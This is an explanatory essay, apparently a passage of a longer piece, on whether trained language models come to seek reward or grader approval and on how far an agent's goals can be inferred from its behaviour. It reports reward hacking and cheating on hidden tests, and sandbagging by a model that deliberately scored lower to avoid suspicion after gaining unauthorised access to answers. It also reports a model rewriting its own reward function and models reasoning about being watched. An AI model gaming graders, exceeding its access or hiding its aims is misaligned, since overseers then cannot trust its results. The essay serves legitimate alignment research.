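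*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes a narrower claim, that current reinforcement learning methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. This is hard to dispute, but Turner also predicted that trained agents would not value reward above other things. Whether he is right depends on what the network is computing when the reward arrives.

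The robot in the example knew nothing about reward when its training began, so it had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model may have such thoughts from the start. If it considers what the hidden tests probably check, writes code to suit them and passes, the update strengthens that reasoning just as it strengthened the robot's trash-grabbing. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one.

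Critics also argued at the time that a model can learn that reward doesn't always match success at the task without stumbling on a reward button, because real graders make mistakes. A model that understands its situation well will usually get slightly more reward by choosing what the grader will accept than by choosing what the task requires.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a model works on 100 coding problems. Five are too hard for it, and another five have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The model passes 90 if it aims to do the task and 95 if it aims to satisfy the grader, because it then guesses what the faulty tests accept. Suppose also that the model can pursue either aim, and at first pursues each half the time.

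If training acted like natural selection, the *replicator equation* would describe the change. This is the continuous-time version of the formula for a type's share of the next generation:

dp/dt = p (f − average f),

where p is a strategy's share and f is its fitness, or in this case its average reward. With two strategies, the odds of one against the other are multiplied by e^((f₁ − f₂)t) after time t. Going from equal odds to 10 to 1 therefore takes

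ln 10 / (0.95 − 0.90) ≈ 46

units of time, where the length of a unit depends on the step size. If the developers repair nine tenths of the faulty tests, the gap shrinks to 0.005 and the change takes about 460 units. Better tests slow the shift towards the grader, but as long as any gap remains they don't stop it.

Policy-gradient training behaves somewhat differently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse models that give each possible output a score and turn the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where adjusting one output's score doesn't affect the others, the score of an output with probability p changes at the rate

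p (r − average reward).

Under the replicator equation, the rate would be r − average reward, without the factor p. Because of this factor, a model trained by policy gradient learns very little about outputs it rarely produces. With a gap of 0.05, going from equal odds to 10 to 1 takes about 145 units under the policy gradient and 46 under the replicator equation. If the model begins by aiming at the grader only 1% of the time, reaching 10 to 1 takes about 1,230 units under the policy gradient and 138 under the replicator equation.

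A model's existing inclinations therefore matter much more here than in the biological formula. Shang and colleagues prove that if an output with mediocre reward starts out more common than the best output, it can gain probability and delay improvement for an arbitrarily long time. Their proofs assume a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients, but they suggest how a habit of aiming at the task could last even where aiming at the grader would get more reward. By the same reasoning, a model that often thinks about graders before reinforcement learning begins would learn to aim at them faster.

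If the two strategies always earn the same reward, the gap is zero and reward does not change the odds between them. The outcome then depends on what the model did at the start and on which strategy is easier for the network to learn.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural candidate in such cases, because it is a simple goal that leads to the rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. The same argument supports similar goals, such as being the version of the model that the developers deploy. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes estimating how strongly training selects a goal by working out which actions the goal would lead to and how much those actions would increase the goal's influence on the deployed model. As *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges, this method leaves out what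 happens when a model reflects on its own motives. It would also need extending if people kept copying the more successful agents after deployment.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known case of training that failed to separate two goals. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent could still avoid obstacles, but it went to the wrong place. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

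The experimenters could reduce the problem by placing the coin elsewhere in some training levels, so that running to the end no longer earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Varying the training works less well against a *reward-seeker*, a model that pursues the grader's approval or the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will also earn full reward in the new situations. More varied training may only give it practice at predicting graders.

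### Models that reason about graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for mentions of graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) does this for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It compares versions that OpenAI saved during one stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The paper defines *metagaming* as reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. In one scenario, a model had to decide whether to falsify a log, and it speculated whether the scoring program would check for particular keywords.

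Metagaming became more common during this training, in tests of both ability and *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its files for a grader more often.

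The model did not always act differently when it reasoned more about graders. In one scenario, it answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it has an incentive to alter. The model came to reason more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful cheating in the training environments stayed very rare throughout.

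Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. In an impossible task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of this stretch and the released model. In a test where the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest there for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

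*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The transcripts can be hard to interpret. The model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was checking its work, and it often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably. Turner points out that a model that mentions reward may only mean doing well, or may be repeating what people write about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that the reason for a misaligned action cannot be read directly from the model's reasoning.

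Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models include evidence from inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, its report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions that guessed what a grader would check and adapted their answers. A monitor of internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers altered Claude Fable 5's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

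The Fable experiment is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it doesn't show that the model wanted reward. A student who knows an examiner's tastes will get better marks than one who forgets them, whether or not the student cares about marks.

Behaviour can be similarly ambiguous. In a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol concealed code in its submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

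An early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. It was clearly considering who might check its work, but it gave up part of its score, so "maximise the score" does not fully describe what it was doing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

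A more direct test is to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a method for doing this. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

The researchers trained beliefs about the grader's preference into the model instead of stating the preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. One model chose what users wanted, reasoning that a grader would reward that choice. To instil the beliefs, the researchers had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, manuals and other documents about a fictional world, and trained the model under study to predict this text. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how an AI responds, so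 that the model could not just copy the behaviour.

In their first attempt, which failed, the documents described only one authority's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. The documents had about the same effect whichever authority they described.

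The final method sets two authorities against each other. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure is

ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

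A positive value means the model favours the grader's preferred option. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a rate is close to 0 or 1. The researchers used the same procedure for quotation marks and ways of handling errors, where there is also no correct choice.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. They attribute this to how that version was trained, and note that it had still moved towards users compared with the original model. Changes in the measure are therefore easier to trust than its absolute level.

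They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same run of reinforcement learning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They trained 36 separate copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The measure changed little when neither authority was the grader, which makes it unlikely that the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

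Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
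| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the logarithmic scale. In a second scenario, about falsifying reports, the gap was also small in the early version and large in the late version.

The late version already broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. In the other condition, it became much more honest. The early version became more honest in both conditions, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. This general effect can't explain why the late version's behaviour depended so heavily on which authority wanted honesty.

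When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished and, according to the documents, disappointing OpenAI's leadership. This is also evidence against the idea that it aimed only to finish its tasks.

The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from versions without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Kimi comes from a different developer, so documents about OpenAI's graders may have been less relevant to it. Neither set of documents mentioned editing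 test files, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

### The same cheating under different instructions

Models that learn the same rewarded behaviour can also generalise from it differently. In a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning then behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

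Reward alone can't explain this result, because both groups of models earned reward by cheating. The groups differed in whether their instructions allowed it. When a model cheats against its instructions, the update may strengthen whatever made it willing to disobey, whereas a model that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told. Permission is only a partial remedy, because measures of this kind can hide the misbehaviour until something in a prompt triggers it, as Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026.

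Reasoning about graders doesn't always come with such misbehaviour either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid's study on o3 and found no misaligned answers, even though the model's metagaming had increased.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model could want a grader's approval for its own sake, or because a low score would lead to retraining that changes its other goals. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both, since the two kinds of model respond to beliefs about the grader in the same way as long as the grader has power over them. Their results are therefore good evidence that the late version of o3 used its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do, but they don't show why.

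They also don't show that the model would interfere with the reward signal itself. A model that passes a test by editing its file still appears to complete the task, whereas a reward optimiser in Turner's sense would take the reward even if the task were plainly not done. In a 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. That model was much less capable than those of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about them.

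The two kinds of reward-seeker would behave differently once nobody was grading them. A model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining would have no reason to seek it once it concluded that nobody could retrain it, and could then pursue its other goals. A model that valued approval for its own sake might imagine a grader and carry on as before, or look for another source of approval. Its developers could not tell from its behaviour in training which it would do.

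## Can an agent's utility function be inferred from its behaviour?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem for agents that behave optimally. They intended it for teaching machines by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

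Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything an agent might do. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a usable answer, but it is a convention, because a weak preference can produce the same choices as a strong one. A rat might care only slightly whether it drinks sugar water or plain water and still choose the sugar water every time.

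### Rewards that fit the same choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. An observer could never detect these changes, however much data they collected. Some are harmless, such as doubling every reward, which alters no choices for the same reason that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no fixed scale.

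Other changes to the reward alter what the agent seems to want. Designers sometimes speed up learning by adding rewards that cancel out over a whole path, and an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an agent's reward includes them. Suppose a rat walks three steps down a corridor to reach sugar water. Its rewards for the steps may be 0, 0 and 1, or they may be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with a loss of 0.3 for stepping back. If the rat doesn't discount later rewards, both versions add up to 1 and lead to the same walks, so the rat may enjoy approaching the sugar water or only drinking it.

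When outcomes are random, even larger differences in utility may not show in behaviour. Suppose a lever gives sugar water half the time and plain water the other half, and a rat has no other way to get either. A rat that values sugar at 2 and water at 0 expects 1 from each press, and so does a rat that values sugar at 0 and water at 2, so the two treat the lever identically. They would behave differently with a lever that always gives sugar, which is worth 2 to the first rat and nothing to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards can depend on what an action leads to, a reward inferred in one environment may be completely wrong about any action whose consequences differ in another.

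As the new lever suggests, watching the agent in more environments can help. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer who sees optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, leaving only harmless differences such as scale.

An agent's mistakes can be informative too. Many methods assume a *noisily rational* agent, which usually picks the better option but sometimes slips. If two options are worth V₁ and V₂, it picks the first with probability

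1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))),

where β is larger for agents that make fewer mistakes. A perfect chooser takes the sugar every time, whether it prefers sugar slightly or enormously. A noisy chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the gap in value is 1, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3. An observer who knows β can therefore work out how much the agent prefers sugar.

This works only if the noise has the assumed form. In Brennan and Lo's lineage, where 75% of members chose A as a hedge against a shared risk, the formula would give A an advantage of about 1.1 even though each member was indifferent. More generally, an observer can't tell two reward functions apart if the assumed model of behaviour predicts the same *policy* (the agent's rule for acting in every situation) for both. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024)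 applies this criterion to agents that don't discount the future at a constant rate.

The remaining ambiguity may not matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards might lead to the same outcome in a given application. A robot that only has to take the rat's place at the original lever could use either set of values.

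### Separating wants from mistakes

The results so far assume that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call whatever turns an agent's reward into behaviour its *planner*, which includes the agent's skill as well as its biases. The observer sees only the result:

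policy = planner(reward).

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the reward, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't determine either number.

Suppose a rat drinks sugar water whenever it can. At least four descriptions fit:

- The rat wants sugar and plans well.
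- The rat hates sugar and always picks the option it likes least.
- The rat wants nothing and follows the rule "drink whatever is sweet".
- The rat wants, at each moment, to make exactly the movement it is about to make.

Testing the four rats with new levers or in new cages wouldn't distinguish them this time, because they would all behave the same way in every cage. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and the descriptions still fit equally well.

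Someone who only wants to predict the rat can use any of the four. The choice matters to someone who wants to help an agent or correct its mistakes. Suppose a helper must serve a guest one of two meals, without knowing which is worth 1 to the guest and which is worth −1. Compared with serving the better meal, serving the worse one loses the guest 2, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if every reward function remains possible, any strategy risks at least half of the worst possible loss, so the helper can't guarantee anything better than the coin toss.

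### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural reply is that the idea of a sugar-hating rat is absurd and scientists should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward.

A sensible description of a woman's behaviour covers what she wants and how she goes wrong. A program that contains this description can also calculate what she does in every situation. A description in which she wants nothing and simply acts this way needs only the code to calculate her actions and a little extra, so it can be at most slightly longer than the sensible one and may well be much shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a description of the same behaviour in which she wants the opposite.

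Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description must be long, because it has to specify the size of every mistake. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would have to include the price each person would have offered without that influence, and similar corrections for every other bias.

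People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about choices like those of the woman with the lottery tickets. They found that people differed on which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The woman may have miscalculated, or she may really hate the thought of ending up with nothing when she could have had $2,400 for certain, but her choices would be the same either way.

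The argument that an agent could want the opposite of what it seems to want is less secure than the argument that it could want nothing. Under a common version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the two reversals take 20 bits, the opposite description becomes about a million times less likely. However, the length of the reversals depends on the programming language, and in a strange enough language the reversed description would be the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and claim only that the two descriptions have comparable lengths in any reasonable language. The simplicity rule doesn't help rule out the description in which the agent wants nothing, since that may be the shortest of all.

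### Assumptions that restore inference

People guess what others want every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what it is reasonable to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The strongest assumption is that the agent makes no mistakes. Economists who infer preferences from choices often rely on it, and it is often close enough to true. But it implies that every failure is intended, so a student who misses her train must have wanted to miss it.

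Noisy rationality can account for occasional mistakes, such as a missed train, but not for habitual ones. If the student misses her train nine Mondays out of ten, an observer using the formula with β = 1 would infer that missing it is worth about 2.2 more to her than catching it. Watching her for another year would only make the observer more confident in that inference.

Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as shortsighted planning, and inferred their strength together with the person's preferences. An observer could then infer that the student wants to catch her train but plans badly in the mornings. The method works only if the observer's model includes the right bias.

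Asking the student what she wants doesn't avoid the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour. An observer who believes her assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. That is reasonable when the question is about a student and a train, but it would be riskier with someone who had a reason to lie.

Observers can also look inside the agent, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot do. The experiments on mice without a working sweet receptor, for instance, showed that a preference for artificial sweeteners depends on taste rather than, say, the colour of the bottle. Even this evidence needs interpreting, because a brain signal that makes an animal come back for more could be interpreted as liking or as part of a rule that involves no wants. Most people would choose the first interpretation, but doing so requires a normative assumption.

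Another approach treats biases as the best a limited brain could do in its ancestral environment. An observer who understood that environment could work out the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". History can still provide evidence about goals without that assumption.

### What selection history adds

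An agent's selection history rules out goals that would have scored badly. Suppose animals that seek bitter plants leave 2% fewer offspring than animals that seek sugar. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of bitter-seekers to sugar-seekers will have fallen to about two billionths of its starting value. An observer who knows the ancestral environment can therefore dismiss most imaginable goals without observing the animals' behaviour.

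But knowing an agent's selection history doesn't help an observer choose between goals that selection favoured equally. A rat that hates sugar but always picks the option it likes least makes the same choices as a rat that wants sugar and plans well, so it leaves as many offspring. To decide between more plausible goals that led to the same choices, an observer needs other evidence, such as which goal would have been easier for a brain to represent, or new choices where the goals would lead to different behaviour.

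Suppose an animal is either a sugar-seeker, which wants sweet food for its own sake, or a fitness maximiser, which wants descendants and eats sweet food for the calories. By Bayes' rule, each observation changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (its probability for a sugar-seeker / its probability for a fitness maximiser).

If the odds between the two hypotheses start at 1 to 1, and the animal's ancestors made a thousand choices between ripe and unripe fruit, the odds after those choices are still 1 to 1. Both hypotheses give every choice the same probability, so each choice multiplies the odds by 1.

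A decoy such as saccharin can help distinguish a sugar-seeker from a fitness maximiser that knows the decoy is worthless. Suppose the sugar-seeker takes it with probability 0.9 and the fitness maximiser with probability 0.1. If the animal takes the decoy on three independent occasions, those choices favour the sugar-seeker by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. Someone who initially favoured the fitness maximiser by 100 to 1 would then favour the sugar-seeker by about 7 to 1. But if the animal merely repeats its first choice out of habit, the three choices count as one and favour the sugar-seeker by only 9 to 1.

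The result also depends on what the animal knows. A fitness maximiser that has never come across saccharin has good reason to treat it as sugar. It then takes the decoy with probability 0.9 as well, and the odds return to 1 to 1. If an observer thinks a fitness maximiser would have an even chance of knowing the difference, seeing the animal take three decoys raises the odds only to about 2 to 1. More decoys don't help, because an ignorant fitness maximiser would keep taking them.

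A test must therefore vary beliefs as well as circumstances. An experimenter could teach one group of animals that the decoy is worthless and leave another group ignorant. Sugar-seekers would take the decoy in both groups, whereas fitness maximisers would take it only in the ignorant group. The experimenter would also have to check that the first group had learned the lesson, since a slow learner would otherwise look like a sugar-seeker. Rats can perhaps learn from the effects of a meal that saccharin has no calories, but nobody can teach them how saccharin affects their number of descendants. Language models are easier to teach, which is why Højmark and colleagues could test for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders.

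### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers can also ask a language model thousands of questions about what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because the order can affect a model's choice.

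They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the answers. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues did not ask about all of them. They concentrated on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes that they had rarely compared.

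If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately, and a lottery's utility was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

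This is good evidence that large models have an as-if utility function, at least for these outcomes and this kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues go further, claiming that value systems have emerged in the models. They found that a simple linear formula could predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when choosing.

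The method can also compare quantities. For N units of some good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two goods both have a = 1 and the first good's b is 2.3 higher, one unit of the first is worth about ten of the second, since ln 10 is about 2.3. By this kind of calculation, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

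Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value their own reproduction. For outcomes in which AIs are copied, they multiplied the AI's similarity to the model by the reproductive benefit, much as Hamilton's rule multiplies relatedness by benefit. The correlation between this score and the model's utilities was moderate and exceeded 50% in some models. They call this part of the study preliminary. A model could rate such outcomes highly without wanting to spread, for instance because it expects AIs with similar values to be good for people.

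The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the models' pre-training text. If that is right, many of these preferences come from learning to predict human writing and are poor evidence of what later training rewarded.

### Changing the wording and the task

If preferences belong to the model, they should not change much when the presentation of the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and inserted unrelated software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across all these changes.

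In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the models' task. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes and which is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the preferences in 37% of the tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question.

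A second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking was stable across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other tasks.

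Exchange rates also varied across the five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, while the rates from any two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The comparison with rewording comes from one model's country preferences, so it doesn't establish how much exchange rates would change if only the wording changed.

These results weaken the objection that fitted preferences depend on trivial details of wording, but they support the more serious objection that fitted preferences depend on context. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, either the reward or the planner may have changed. One could keep a single utility function by letting it depend on the task as well as the outcome, much as one can make the vole's choices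 consistent by describing them as choices between whole days. But a developer could not then infer what the model prefers in one task from utilities measured in another.

The values a model expresses also seem to depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in long ones.

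### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A person who strongly prefers one charity to another might work harder to win money for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar effect in seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving lives from various groups and about political policies. On average, these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

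The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome that ranked high for that model, and the other used one that ranked low. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which version of the prompt each came from.

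The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. But the models could write better entries when an instruction stressed that doing well was important. Those entries won 76.8% of comparisons, and the instruction reliably helped in 25 of the 28 combinations.

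The models may not have believed in the sponsor, whereas an instruction to try hard works whether or not anyone funds anything. In a further experiment, the prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, and the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without a sponsor. So a stated consequence can affect the quality of the work, though training against harmful requests might produce this effect even in a model that expects no real consequences.

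Zhou and Ackerman's result is good evidence that one can't assume a fitted utility will act as a motive in other settings, though it doesn't show that the preferences never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

### Recovering what training rewarded

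An observer might also want to know what reward produced a model. This is easier in one respect, because the observer can compare the model before and after training. *IR³* (2026) uses such a comparison for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers. The method assumes that

probability after training = probability before × e^reward / constant,

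where the constant is the same for all answers to a given prompt. If one answer became four times as common and another stayed the same, the first had a reward about 1.39 higher, since ln 4 is about 1.39.

No one can list every possible answer, so the method trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from among several by the original model. The network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score, and these scores serve as the recovered reward. *IR³* acknowledges that different rewards could have produced the same model, and does not claim to find the exact one used in training.

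The formula could also give the wrong reward for behaviour the model never tried during training. An untried way of cheating, for example, may be about as rare after training as before, so the formula would give it an unremarkable reward even if the grader would have given it full marks.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to audit models, as *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) had, and estimates a probability for each of many possible rewards instead of settling on one. The range narrows as evidence comes in, and the method flags unfamiliar prompts where the inferred reward is unreliable. Bou and colleagues also trained a model with the inferred reward, and its toxic output fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is a useful check, but rewards that work equally well for one training task can still disagree about another.

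Even a perfect reconstruction of the selection criterion would leave the agent's internal goal uncertain. In its training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. Knowing that the reward was for the coin would have misleadingly made "reach the coin" seem the more likely goal.

### How far the inferences go

The safest inferences are about similar choices in similar conditions. Fitted utilities can predict a model's answers to new questions of the same form, and a rat's past lever presses can predict its next one. It is also safe to reject a goal that predicts choices the agent clearly doesn't make, provided the agent has the knowledge and ability to make them.

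Finding out which of several correlated things an agent pursues requires a distribution shift that separates them. For a rat, this might mean separating sweetness from calories, and for a coding model, separating finished work from passed tests. The agent also has to know that the two no longer go together. An exchange rate between lives and money inferred from answers to questions without context needs a similar check before anyone applies it to a model that is writing news articles or advising a hospital.

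Behaviour alone cannot establish which of an agent's choices are mistakes, or whether the agent wants something or merely follows a rule that always has the same effects. Evidence about its internal workings can make one description much more plausible than another, but interpreting that evidence requires an assumption about what wanting looks like in a brain or a network. People have long made such assumptions about one another and have fairly good reasons to trust those assumptions. They have much less experience with language models, which learned to talk about wants by predicting what people write.
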